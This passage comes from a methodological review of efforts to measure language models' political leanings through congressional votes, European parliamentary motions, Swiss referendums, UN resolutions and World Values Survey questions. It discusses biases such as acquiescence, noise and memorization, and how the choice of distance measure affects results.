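| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.75 |
| Average | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.34 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet's average score is very close to the median voter's, but the model is slightly to the right of strong Republicans on guns and to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare and spending. Mistral Large and GLM 5 Turbo have nearly the same average score, but their scores differ on almost every issue. Across all models and issues, about half of the scores are below 0, which is to the left of strong Democrats, and about 3% are above 1, which is to the right of strong Republicans.

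These issue scores are rough, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single score. Immigration, for example, has only four questions, and most models score 0.00, 0.50 or 0.94 on it. Changing one or two answers seems to be enough to move a model from the strong Democrats almost to the strong Republicans.

The researchers also measured inconsistency. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1 and took the variance, which is 0 if all the answers are on one side and 1 if they split evenly. If *s* is the share of conservative answers, the variance is 4*s*(1 − *s*). The median voter's variance was 0.79, which corresponds to a split of about 73 to 27. The models averaged 0.60, or about 82 to 18, close to the 0.61 for strong partisans. The models' survey answers were therefore fairly consistently liberal, with a few strong exceptions.

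The models' votes on bills and court cases are more scattered. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each vote by whether it matched that of the typical Republican or the typical Democrat, and describe the models as split about evenly between the two. This is true for court cases, where the median variance is 0.99, but for bills it is 0.66, or a split of about 79 to 21. Members of Congress, measured against their own party, have a median variance of 0.19, or about 95 to 5.

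Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. If so, some of the models' apparent moderation on bills is noise, because a model that voted at random would also land near the middle of the parties.

### A model that says yes to everything

Noise pulls a model's measured position towards the centre, but acquiescence, the tendency to endorse a statement regardless of its content, can push it to either side. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10% in surveys of people.

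Suppose a model votes on four bills, all with a cutpoint of 0 and a discrimination of size 2. Three favour the left (*a* = −2) and one favours the right (*a* = 2). The model votes yes on all of them without regard to content. Let *p* be the probability that a voter at *x* says yes to the right-wing bill, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−2*x*)). The same voter says yes to each left-wing bill with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability of four yes votes is

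(1 − *p*)³ × *p*

This product is largest when *p* = 1/4. Solving 1 / (1 + e^(−2*x*)) = 1/4 gives *x* = −ln(3)/2, or about −0.55, which places the model moderately to the left. If there were two bills of each kind and the model behaved identically, the product would be (1 − *p*)² × *p*², which peaks at *p* = 1/2, and the model would be placed at the centre, 0. If three of the four bills favoured the right, the same behaviour would place it at +0.55.

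A standard normal prior, which pulls estimates towards 0, would only move the estimate from −0.55 to about −0.42. More bills make the problem worse. With four bills, the standard error is 0.58, so the researcher would at least see that the estimate is uncertain. With 400 bills in the same proportions, the estimate is still −0.55 but the standard error falls to 0.06, so a model with no politics appears to be reliably left of centre.

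Real models have shown the opposite habit. Barmettler asked nine models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, and in German Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of them. It rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where yes was the conservative one. Mistral Large voted no on 83% of the referendums, again on both progressive and conservative proposals. The referendums included 23 progressive and 17 conservative proposals. With cutpoints of 0 and discriminations of size 2, a voter who rejected all 40 would score +0.15, slightly right of centre, only because more of the proposals were progressive.

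Barmettler found the habit by calculating the yes rate separately for proposals that favour each side, and anyone who scales models on votes should do the same. A more formal remedy is to give each model *m* its own term for readiness to say yes:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a*(*x* − *c*) + *t*(*m*))))

For a model that always says yes, *t* grows without limit and *x* is correctly left undetermined. The remedy needs some bills that favour the left and some that favour the right, because if every bill favoured the left, a left-wing model and one that says yes to everything would give the same answers.

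The majority party's leaders choose most of the bills that reach the House floor, so a model inclined to vote Yay would look more Republican on the bills of a Republican House and more Democratic on those of a Democratic one. Llama 3.2 1B may be such a model. It is among the most liberal models on the full set of bills, but Aldahoul and colleagues name Llama 3.2 as one of the two most Republican-leaning models in a separate comparison limited to 2023–24, when Republicans controlled the House. The comparisons use different methods, so this isn't proof. But when the researchers shuffled the order of Yay, Nay and Abstain, the 1B model's votes agreed with one another no better than chance, so its position shouldn't count as evidence of a political leaning.

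### What a hypothetical vote leaves out

Legislators vote under pressure from party leaders, which models don't face. Members at the extremes vote with their party more often than moderates do. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) finds that NOMINATE scores exaggerate this link, compared with positions estimated from several kinds of data, because the same votes are used to calculate both the position and the measure of loyalty. A legislator's ideal point therefore partly reflects party discipline. If discipline pushes the two parties apart, a model with the same policy views as a typical Democrat would score nearer the centre than that Democrat. This is another reason to be cautious about the finding that models are moderate by the standards of Congress.

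Legislators also bargain and protest with their votes, whereas language models judge each bill alone from a short description. A member may support a bad bill in return for a bridge, or because a worse bill would follow if it failed. Others vote against a bill they largely agree with, to protest that it doesn't go far enough. When a left-wing Democrat does this, she votes with the Republicans, and the ideal-point model places her further right than her views are. A language model that shared her views exactly would still vote differently from her on that bill. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) simulates the errors that protest votes cause and looks for strategic votes in the House from 2019 to 2022.

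The third missing element is agenda control. Legislators vote on bills their leaders let through, often after the leaders have estimated the votes. Legislators know what will happen if a bill fails, but a model has to infer it, so the model's *n* in the formula above may differ from theirs. If it does, the cutpoint also differs, and a projection that uses the legislators' cutpoint will misplace the model.

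### Memory of real bills

Models' training data also covers many of these votes. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using such models in economics, tested GPT-4o on a sample of 10,000 bills introduced in Congress between 1973 and 2016. The model received the first half of each bill's description and was asked for the rest. It reproduced the second half word for word for 344 bills, and still did so for 330 when told to ignore any information from after the bill was introduced.

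The same paper reports that GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time. This is much weaker evidence of memory than the completed texts, because only 7.4% of the bills passed, so predicting failure every time would have been right 92.6% of the time.

Models also contain a good deal of information about the legislators. In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, O'Hagan and Schein (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to assign ideological scores to the senators of 2015–16, and the results correlated highly with the senators' scores on DW-NOMINATE, a relative of W-NOMINATE. A model role-playing a member of Congress could therefore use learned information about who supported a bill, or it might side with whoever won. In either case, its vote would reflect the historical record more than its response to the policy.

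Researchers can test for memorization with bills from after a model's release, which can't be in its original training data. Barmettler compared how often models matched the popular result in referendums before and after their release. Command A's rate fell from 80.0% to 75.0% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 75.0% to 62.5%. Neither drop was statistically significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so one referendum changes the rate by 12.5 points and the comparison can't rule out memorization. *Large Language Models* recommends models with published weights for this kind of test.

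### Comparing models with each other

The models' positions relative to each other may still be informative. All the models are given the same bills and the same prompt, and none faces pressure from party leaders or constituents. If one model regularly supports tax cuts that another rejects, their expressed positions differ under those conditions, even if neither can sensibly be called "as conservative as the average Republican".

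This works for anything that affects all models equally. No model is subject to party discipline, for example, so it can't explain a difference between two of them. But Grok votes no far more often than GPT-5.4, and a large recent model has probably memorised more bills than a small old one. Those differences can change the order of the models as well as their distance from Congress. A ranking is worth reporting once the yes rates are similar on left-wing and right-wing bills and the order stays the same on bills from after the models' release. Even then, as GLM 5 Turbo shows, a model's rank on bills may tell us little about its answers to a survey.

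## Placing models among the parties of several countries

A model that sits left of centre among American senators might be a moderate in the Netherlands. A researcher can test this by having the model vote on Dutch motions too, but each country's votes produce a separate scale, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

### What two scales need in common

Converting positions from one scale to another means finding how far the zero has moved and how much the unit has stretched:

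position on scale B = *m* + *k* × (position on scale A)

With two unknowns, a researcher needs at least two fixed points that appear on both scales. These can come from people who voted in both places, questions that both groups answered, or outside ratings that cover both. For example, the House and Senate vote on some of the same proposals, and American researchers use these "bridge votes" to put both chambers on one scale. The Dutch and Spanish parliaments have no members or motions in common, so a comparison between them depends on outside ratings.

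The Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES) provides such ratings on scales from 0 to 10. Its 2024 wave asked 609 political scientists about 279 parties, according to Pew Research Center's *NATO Gets High Marks From Member States*. As an example, if experts give economic ratings of 3 and 7 to the Dutch parties at −1 and +1 on the Dutch voting scale, and ratings of 4 and 6 to the Spanish parties at −1 and +1 on the Spanish voting scale, then one unit on the voting scale equals two CHES points in the Netherlands and one in Spain. A model at −0.5 on both voting scales would score 4 in the Netherlands and 4.5 in Spain.

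This only works if experts in different countries use the ratings in the same way. Bakker, Jolly and colleagues (2014), in *The European Common Space*, asked whether a 4 in Sweden is the same as a 4 in the United Kingdom. They had a way to check, because the 2010 survey asked every expert to rate the same three fictional parties as well as the real ones. Their model gives each expert *i* two correction terms:

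*a*(*i*) + *b*(*i*) × (rating of party *j*) = true position of party *j* + error

The term *a* corrects for an expert who places every party too far to one side, and *b* for one who spreads the parties too widely or too narrowly. Bakker and colleagues studied 224 experts and 118 parties in 14 countries and found that the experts understood the economic dimension in similar ways. The social dimension is harder to compare between countries. *Analyzing the cross-national comparability of party positions* (2020), which used fictional parties from the 2014 survey, notes that different issues form the core of that dimension in different countries. We should therefore trust comparisons of economic scores between countries more than comparisons of GAL-TAN scores.

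CHES covers European parties, so comparing them with American ones requires a way to link the two. In *Bridging the pond*, Struthers, Hare and Bakker (2019) compared two possible links: fictional parties, and scholars of European politics who live in the United States and can rate parties in both places. They were optimistic about using the scholars.

The same language model can vote in every parliament, but using the models as the common voters would assume that a model has the same position in Dutch as in Spanish, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

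### Motions from three parliaments

PoliBias, the benchmark in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, uses CHES ratings to link the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The researchers collected motions and kept only the clauses that propose an action, because the preambles contain arguments that might persuade a model. They coded each party's vote as 1 if it supported the motion and −1 if it opposed it, and coded abstentions in Spain as 0. The Spanish records list votes by individual members, so the researchers used the majority vote within each party.

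The next step was to learn how votes correspond to CHES ratings. The researchers used partial least squares, a regression method that looks for combinations of votes that vary together with the experts' ratings. Principal component analysis would instead find whatever divides the parties most, which might be government against opposition. The fitted mapping is a weighted sum:

predicted CHES score = *c* + Σ *b*(*j*) × *v*(*j*)

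Here *v*(*j*) is the vote on motion *j*, *b*(*j*) is the motion's weight and *c* is a constant. The economic dimension and GAL-TAN each have their own sum. To check the mapping, the researchers left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from the others. The votes explained 81–97% of the variance in the ratings.

Finally, the researchers had each model vote on the same motions at temperature 0, instructing it to answer only "for" or "against" (or "abstain" in Spain). They then applied the mapping to its votes.

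| | Netherlands | Norway | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2022–24 | 2018–24 | 2016–25 |
| Motions | 2,701 | 10,584 | 2,480 |
| Parties | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Position of the models | About 4–6 on economics and 5–6 on GAL-TAN | Further left and closer to the GAL end than in the Netherlands | Slightly further right on economics, with similar GAL-TAN scores |
| Parties nearby | Progressive parties on economics; DENK, ChristenUnie and CDA on GAL-TAN | Labour, Socialist Left, Red and the Greens | PSOE, ERC and Junts |

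The paper concludes that models are centre-left on economics and liberal on social questions in all three countries. The Dutch results don't fit the liberal label. The models score 5 to 6 on GAL-TAN, near parties with moderate or mildly traditional views, while the Dutch progressive parties score about 1 to 2. "Centre-left" is also a loose description of economic scores of 4 to 6, which straddle the middle of the scale.

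The Dutch models look centrist on the map, but when the researchers counted how often each model voted with each party, the models agreed most with left-wing and progressive parties and least with the far-right PVV and FvD.

### Whether noise could put models in the middle

Noisy voting could produce exactly this combination. Suppose a model votes with one party on a share *r* of the motions and tosses a coin on the rest. The coin tosses average out to 0, so the model's expected score is

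*c* + *r* × (party's score − *c*)

The constant *c* is the score of a voter who abstains on everything. If *c* is 5 and the party is at 1.5 on GAL-TAN, a model that follows the party on half the motions and votes at random on the rest scores 3.25. If it follows the party on only a fifth of them, it scores 4.3, close to the middle, although it still votes with the party 60% of the time. A model that votes entirely at random scores 5.

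Several coin-tossers would also land close together. If all 2,701 Dutch motions had equal weight and a party 5 points from *c* voted in line with every weight, the standard deviation of a coin-tosser's score would be 5/√2,701, or about 0.1 points. The real weights are uneven, so the actual standard deviation would be larger. Even so, a tight cluster of models is not in itself evidence that they share a political position.

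A habit of voting "for" has a different effect. If a model's votes have nothing to do with content, and *e* is its share of "for" votes minus its share of "against" votes, its expected score on each dimension is *c* + *e* × Σ *b*(*j*). The expected scores of models that differ only in *e* therefore fall on a straight line across the chart. The Spanish models form a nearly straight diagonal, but that could also happen because economic and social positions are correlated among Spanish parties, in which case the mapping would put almost any voter near a diagonal. The paper doesn't report each model's share of "for" votes, which would help to decide between these explanations.

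GPT-4o mini was not voting at random, since it gave its answers with near certainty and rarely changed them when the researchers reworded the prompt. But the mapping would pull even a perfectly consistent model towards *c* if the model divided the motions in a way that no party does. The leave-one-out check can't detect this problem because it only involves parties.

A better check would be to shuffle each model's votes among the motions a few hundred times and map each shuffled set. Shuffling keeps the number of "for" votes but removes any connection with content. If the model's real position falls among the shuffled ones, we can't infer its politics from the map. PoliBias has no such baseline, and until someone runs one, the Dutch score of 5 to 6 shouldn't be cited as evidence that models have moderate social views. The agreement rates are better evidence of a left-wing lean, although a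 habit of voting "for" could inflate them if left-wing parties support more motions than right-wing ones.

The models are also old and small. Six of the eight general-purpose ones have 7 to 9 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B, Gemma2-9B, DeepSeek-7B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B), and the other two are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. The results therefore describe a generation of models that few people would choose in late 2026. Only one model is Chinese, so the results can't show much about the effect of a model's origin. The study also included a Norwegian and a Spanish model, NorskGPT and Aguila-7B, and both agreed most with left-wing parties, like the rest.

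Another experiment in the paper doesn't use the mapping. The researchers told the models that a particular party had proposed a motion, then compared their votes with those on the same motion without a party name. A model that votes "for" on 60% of motions without a name and 50% with the name of Spain's far-right VOX would have an index of −10. Support usually fell when the named party was right-wing, and GPT-4o mini showed this strongly in all three countries. Because the text of the motion stays the same, differences in content can't explain the drop. However, the experiment measures a reaction to party names rather than a position on policy.

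### Swiss questionnaires and referendums

Another way to avoid the linking problem is to place models from many countries on one country's scale. Barmettler did this in Switzerland with the Smartvote questionnaire and the federal referendums from the previous section.

He put the 75 Smartvote questions to 72 models in German, together with arguments for and against each proposal. The models answered yes, rather yes, rather no or no, which he coded as 100, 75, 25 and 0. He left out eight questions about budgets because they didn't fit this format, a limitation because left and right often differ most on spending. He also excluded one duplicate model and those with too many refusals or missing answers, which left 66 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel.

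The map comes from a principal component analysis of the answers that members of parliament gave to the same questions. Its two dimensions account for 66.8% of the variation in those answers, and the first closely follows the usual order of the parties from left to right. All 66 models fall in one small area to the left of the average member, nearest the Green Liberals and the centrist party Die Mitte. The models vary less on the first dimension than members do within four of the six parties.

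Model origin did not predict a model's position (*p* = 0.872), and any undetected difference is probably small because the models cluster so tightly. Their average is 3.64 standard deviations from the average member of parliament, using the standard deviation between models. Even if the Chinese and American averages were a full standard deviation apart, the gap would be only about 27% of that distance. This is good evidence for the convergence claim on Swiss domestic policy. It doesn't bear on views of the Chinese state, which Smartvote has no reason to cover, and models might diverge more in other languages.

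The map and the agreement scores again differ somewhat. Models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party, but on the map the models are closer to the centre. This may be partly because their answers are mild. A model that answers "rather yes" wherever a left-wing politician answers "yes", and "rather no" wherever she answers "no", lands halfway between her and a respondent who always gives the midpoint.

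The referendums took place between March 2021 and March 2026. Barmettler presented them to nine leading models using the official voter booklets, in four languages and at three levels of detail. His main analysis uses the short German summary. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of those questions, which left eight models.

| | Smartvote | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 66 | 8 |
| Questions | 67 policy questions | 48 federal votes |
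| Answers | Four-point scale | Yes or no |
| Compared with | 184 members of parliament | Official recommendations of six parties |
| Highest agreement | Mostly Social Democrats and Greens | Mostly Die Mitte and FDP |
| Average correlation for the eight models | −0.77 | +0.34 |

The last row gives the correlation between a party's left-right position and a model's agreement with it, so a negative value means the model agrees more with the left. The correlation rose for all eight models (*p* = 0.008, the lowest value this test can give with eight models). Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, compared with 6 for the centre-right FDP. Barmettler warns against giving much weight to the sizes of these changes because the answer format also changed.

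None of the eight referendum correlations differs significantly from zero on its own, which is unsurprising with only six parties. The evidence that the left-wing pattern disappears is therefore stronger than the evidence for a new peak in the centre.

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that Smartvote's questions are about principles, while referendums present specific bills with costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals once the costs are clear will agree less with the left, even if its views on left-right questions haven't changed. This explanation fits Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large, which voted no on almost everything, but it fits the other six models less well because none of them voted yes significantly more or less than half the time.

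He rejects two alternative explanations. Exposure to both sides' arguments can't be the cause, because the Smartvote questions included arguments and the short referendum summaries didn't. He argues that the change to yes-or-no answers would lower agreement overall but wouldn't reverse the order of the parties.

He also argues that memory of the results can't explain the shift, because knowing who won doesn't determine which party a model agrees with.

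Knowing the referendum results could still affect a model's placement indirectly. A model that reproduced every result would agree most with the party most often on the winning side, which may well be a centre party, since it can side with either wing. GPT-5.4 matched the popular result in 97.9% of the referendums, so it remains a serious possibility that at least that model answered from memory.

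The two instruments also cover different policies. Researchers could test whether the format or the subject matter causes the shift by rewriting the referendum proposals as short Smartvote-style questions and giving both versions to the same models. For now, a model's place among Swiss parties depends on the instrument, and the finding on model origin applies only to Smartvote.

### Legislatures that almost never divide

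Nobody can build a comparable scale from the votes of China's National People's Congress, because they are nearly unanimous. In March 2026, its delegates approved the new five-year plan by 2,758 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions (Changhao, 2026). The most contested item of the session was the Supreme People's Court's work report, which passed by 2,703 to 44, with 15 abstentions. The losing side had 1.6% of the votes, below W-NOMINATE's default threshold, so the method would discard every vote of the session.

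Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because these totals don't show whether the delegates who opposed one report also opposed another. A model that voted yes on everything would match at least 97% of the delegates on every item, whatever its politics. Newsday (2026) describes the votes as ceremonial and designed to show unity, so even a record of how each delegate voted might reveal little about what delegates prefer.

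Researchers can have Chinese models vote on Dutch motions or Swiss referendums, but they can't check whether a Chinese model votes like a Chinese politician, as they can with American models and members of Congress.

### United Nations votes as a bridge

The Chinese government votes on the same resolutions as other member states in the United Nations General Assembly. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) used these votes to estimate a position for each state from 1946 to 2012. Its ideal-point model has two cutpoints, so that abstaining falls between yes and no. Resolutions that recur from year to year link the sessions, which makes positions comparable over time. The positions lie on a single dimension that reflects a state's stance towards the US-led liberal order.

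*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) added four models to this scale. Chupilkin had them vote on the full texts of 5,555 resolutions from 1946 to 2025 and told them not to assume that they represented any country. He then compared them with the five permanent members of the Security Council. The third column below is calculated from his totals.

| Model | Support for the 2,104 resolutions that the US opposed and China and Russia backed | Support for the other 3,451 | Nearest permanent member, 2001–25 | Distance from the US, 2001–25 |
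|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.1% | 98.1% | Russia | 2.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.4% | 91.6% | Russia | 2.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.2% | 85.5% | Russia | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek | 36.1% | 38.9% | France | 1.46 |

Three American models are closest to Russia, the Chinese one is closest to France, and all four are furthest from the United States. These results are very different from what we would expect if models expressed their home governments' foreign policy. Each model's nearest country stayed the same when Chupilkin repeated the analysis, matching the data and procedures of Bailey and colleagues as closely as he could.

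It is less clear that the positions reflect foreign-policy views. GPT-5 supports nearly every resolution and DeepSeek supports far fewer, but for both, support barely depends on whether the United States opposed China and Russia. Only Claude's support drops substantially, by 20 percentage points. These positions may partly reflect the mix of proposals, as with the imaginary model that said yes to every bill. DeepSeek may look closer to the West mainly because it often votes no.

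Chupilkin also calculated a simpler agreement score, which gives full credit for the same vote and three-quarters credit when only one side abstains. On this score, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude are closest to China rather than Russia, but he attributes this to China's own high rate of support.

Chupilkin suggests that models respond to the principles in a resolution and not to the diplomacy around it. All four models supported a 2024 resolution against an arms race in outer space, which passed by 128 votes to 50. It calls for peaceful use and verifiable agreements, but it also welcomes a draft treaty from China and Russia. A model could easily vote yes because of the call for peaceful use.

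The selection of resolutions makes this worse. Chupilkin used only resolutions that passed, and *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly* (Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby, 2022) explains that most of these are adopted without a vote. Its database also includes failed drafts, amendments and votes on single paragraphs. The subjects are uneven too. Israel-related issues made up about a quarter of the resolutions adopted with a vote, according to *Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2019*, so a model's views on one conflict can greatly affect its overall position.

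An earlier study of UN votes, using different models, found a different pattern. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini to vote as the delegate of an unnamed country on 5,602 roll calls from 1946 to 2012. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Gemini agreed with China and disagreed with the United States, which ranked 181st of 200 delegations in agreement with Gemini. The other three models agreed slightly with the United States and disagreed with China, GPT-4o mini most of all.

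The two studies put OpenAI's models in quite different places, but they also used different model versions, prompts and measures. Both found that Chinese models don't vote like the Chinese government. Together they tested only three Chinese models, two of them versions of DeepSeek, which is too few to establish a general effect of model origin.

Neither result measures the models' knowledge of diplomacy, because a model can correctly predict that the United States will vote no and still vote yes itself. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) asked models to predict how particular countries would vote. GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 0.823, where guessing would give about 0.5 on a yes-or-no question.

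UN votes are the best available way to place China, Russia, the United States and Europe on a common scale, but only for foreign policy. A position towards the US-led order can't be converted into a position on taxes or abortion. A stronger test would include failed drafts and amendments, and would fit a separate term for each model's tendency to say yes. It would also report results with and without the resolutions on Israel, and compare each model's support for resolutions the United States backed with its support for those the United States opposed. If a model supports both groups at the same rate, its nearest country is not worth reporting.

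## Comparing models with national publics in cross-national surveys

Surveys let researchers compare a model with ordinary people instead of politicians. China's legislature provides no usable votes, but Chinese citizens have answered the same international surveys as Americans, Russians and many others for more than two decades. The largest, the World Values Survey (WVS), asks the same questions about values and politics in many countries. Its seventh wave collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026).

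### From a questionnaire to a distance

Researchers first choose questions that have the same wording and answer options in every country and that a model can sensibly answer. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) excluded questions that name a country's own parties or ask about the respondent's health or life satisfaction. That left 101 questions, 13 of them on economic fairness and work.

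The researcher asks the model each survey question many times and records the share of answers that each option receives. The researcher then calculates the same shares for the survey respondents in each country, usually excluding those who gave no answer. A formula turns the two sets of shares into a distance for each question, and the average over all questions is the model's distance from that country's public. This method assumes that a question measures the same thing in every country (measurement invariance).

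Some survey questions have no answers from the country of interest. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* that the WVS lacks Chinese responses to some items on security and political regimes. These items would be among the most informative about attitudes to the Chinese state.

### The choice of distance

Suppose Americans and Chinese answer a four-option question as follows, and a model always picks option two. The numbers are invented.

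| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Chinese | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 3.0 |
| Model | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |

A comparison of means makes the model look perfectly American, although 70% of Americans chose a different answer. The Wasserstein distance avoids this. It is the smallest amount of movement that turns one distribution into the other, counting both the share of answers moved and the number of steps each one moves. For ordered options it is

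*W* = Σ |*F*(*k*) − *G*(*k*)|

where *F*(*k*) and *G*(*k*) are the shares of answers at option *k* or lower, and the sum runs over every option except the last. The American shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the model's are 0, 1 and 1, so the distance is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8 steps. The Chinese shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which gives 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.2 steps. The model is still closer to the Americans. But the two publics are only 1.0 step apart, so the model is almost as far from the Americans as the Chinese are. Dividing by 3, the largest possible distance, puts the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

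Wedgwood and colleagues use Wasserstein distance for ordered options and total variation distance for unordered ones. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, and it ignores how far apart the options are. The choice of measure can change which model is closer to the Americans. A second model that always picks option one is further from them than the first model by Wasserstein distance (1.0 against 0.8) but closer by total variation (0.6 against 0.7). Among models that never vary their answer, the one closest to the public picks its most common answer under total variation and its median answer under Wasserstein.

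Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common choice, also ignores the order of the options. When measured from the public to the model, it is infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people give, as in this example. It works better when the model spreads its answers across the options. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) used it on a question about having homosexual neighbours and found that Google's older model PaLM was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands. The result on a single question can therefore differ greatly from the Western pattern that most studies report.

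All of these distances mix a public's position with its internal disagreement. If everyone in a country picks option three, a model that always picks option two is 1 step away. If half the country picks option one and half picks option four, the same model is 1.5 steps away, even though that country's mean, 2.5, is closer to the model's answer. A model whose answers vary little will therefore tend to look closer to publics that agree among themselves.

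Models often vary less than people. Czolgowski and Iyasele had the Polish model Bielik answer as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, and asked how important God was in his life on a scale from 1 to 10. Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of the matching Americans answered 10. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with European Social Survey respondents and found that the models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst. The paper warns that differences in how readily people give extreme answers could explain part of the pattern, especially for Claude Opus 4.7 and a large Mistral model, which tend to answer at the midpoint. Researchers should calculate each public's distance from an imaginary respondent who always picks the midpoint, and check whether the public nearest to that respondent is also the nearest to the model.

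### Twenty models compared with Americans and Chinese

Haslett and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models resemble their home publics. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, which has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and 19 WVS questions on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are justifiable. Each model answered 20 times for each combination of language (English or Chinese) and persona (American, Chinese or none).

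The researchers standardised each person's and each model's ratings to a mean of 0, then calculated the cosine similarity between them. After this standardisation, cosine similarity is the same as correlation. A value of 1 means the same pattern of high and low ratings, and 0 means no relation. A habit of rating everything highly does not affect the result, which protects against acquiescence. The drawback is that two publics would look identical if their ratings had the same order and spacing, even if one found every action less justifiable than the other did.

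| | Moral foundations | WVS |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American respondents | 517 and 515 | 2,808 and 2,357 |
| Models in the main analysis | 20 | 15 |
| Extra similarity to Americans over Chinese | About 0.18 | 0.30 |
| How much smaller this gap is for Chinese models | No detectable difference | 0.03 |
| Average gain when the language matches the public | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Average gain when the persona matches the public | 0.014 | 0.038 |

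Every model's answers were closer to those of the American respondents than to those of the Chinese respondents, even though the main analysis compared Chinese respondents with the models' answers in Chinese. On the WVS questions, the gap was about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones. The difference is statistically significant, but the regression treats each pairing of a person and a model as a separate observation, about 77,000 in all. The 15 models come from ten labs, so the result is weak evidence about Chinese and American models in general.

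Haslett and colleagues describe the effect of Chinese prompts and personas as slight. The effect is somewhat larger than the gains in the table suggest, because switching to Chinese also makes a model less similar to Americans. Switching from English with an American persona to Chinese with a Chinese persona narrows the WVS gap by about 2 × (0.042 + 0.038) = 0.16. If the average gap is 0.30, the switch reduces it from roughly 0.38 to 0.22. This is a substantial change, but the models remain closer to Americans than to Chinese people.

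Removing the care items from the moral questionnaire shrinks the gap by about a third, because Americans and models rated care highly while Chinese respondents rated it about average. On the WVS, the largest single contribution, about a tenth of the gap, comes from the question about homosexuality. Chinese models rated homosexuality slightly more justifiable than American models did, the opposite of what the creator claim predicts.

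The WVS result is sounder than the moral questionnaire result. On the questionnaire, even the average Chinese profile resembled individual Americans slightly more than individual Chinese, so part of the models' lean towards Americans may reflect how much Chinese respondents differ from one another. That can't explain all of it, because all 20 models leaned further towards the Americans than the Chinese average did. The WVS comparison doesn't have this problem, but it excludes five models that refused at least one question every time.

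These results support the convergence claim for personal ethics. They don't test how models view governments or the Communist Party, because none of the 19 WVS questions is about either.

### The Inglehart-Welzel map

The Inglehart-Welzel map summarises ten WVS indicators in two dimensions, which makes it easy to see which countries a model's answers resemble. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) assigns the indicators to these dimensions as follows.

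| Traditional to secular-rational | Survival to self-expression |
|---|---|
| Importance of God | Happiness |
| Justifiability of abortion | Justifiability of homosexuality |
| National pride | Signing petitions |
| Respect for authority | Trust in other people |
| Qualities to encourage in children, such as independence or obedience | Priority of free speech and participation over order and prices |

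Nguyen and Ahmad built their map from 88 countries with complete data. They averaged each country's answers, standardised the averages and reduced them to two principal components, which they then converted to the units of the published map:

*x* = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

*y* = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A higher *x* means stronger self-expression values, and a higher *y* means more secular values. The researchers then projected each model onto the finished map, using the same standardisation and weights they had used to build it.

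Each country's position on the map is an average of many people's answers, but a model's answers can be as extreme as one person's. Four of the models, including GPT-4o, always gave homosexuality the maximum score of 10. A country could average 10 only if every respondent gave that score. A model can therefore land beyond every country on the map, and even the nearest country may be far from it.

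### A replication and a test of reliability

Nguyen and Ahmad set out to repeat a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues, which had placed five GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They tested twelve models, two of which refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten were all in the self-expressive half of the map. GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18), close to the earlier average of (3.35, 0.50).

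They then asked how far each answer depends on chance and on the prompt. For each model *m* and question *q*, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ(seed) + σ(prompt)) / σ(culture)

The first term is the standard deviation of a model's answers over ten random seeds. The second is the standard deviation over 30 system prompts, which are ten descriptions of an ordinary person, each written in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. The denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means noise exceeds the differences between models.

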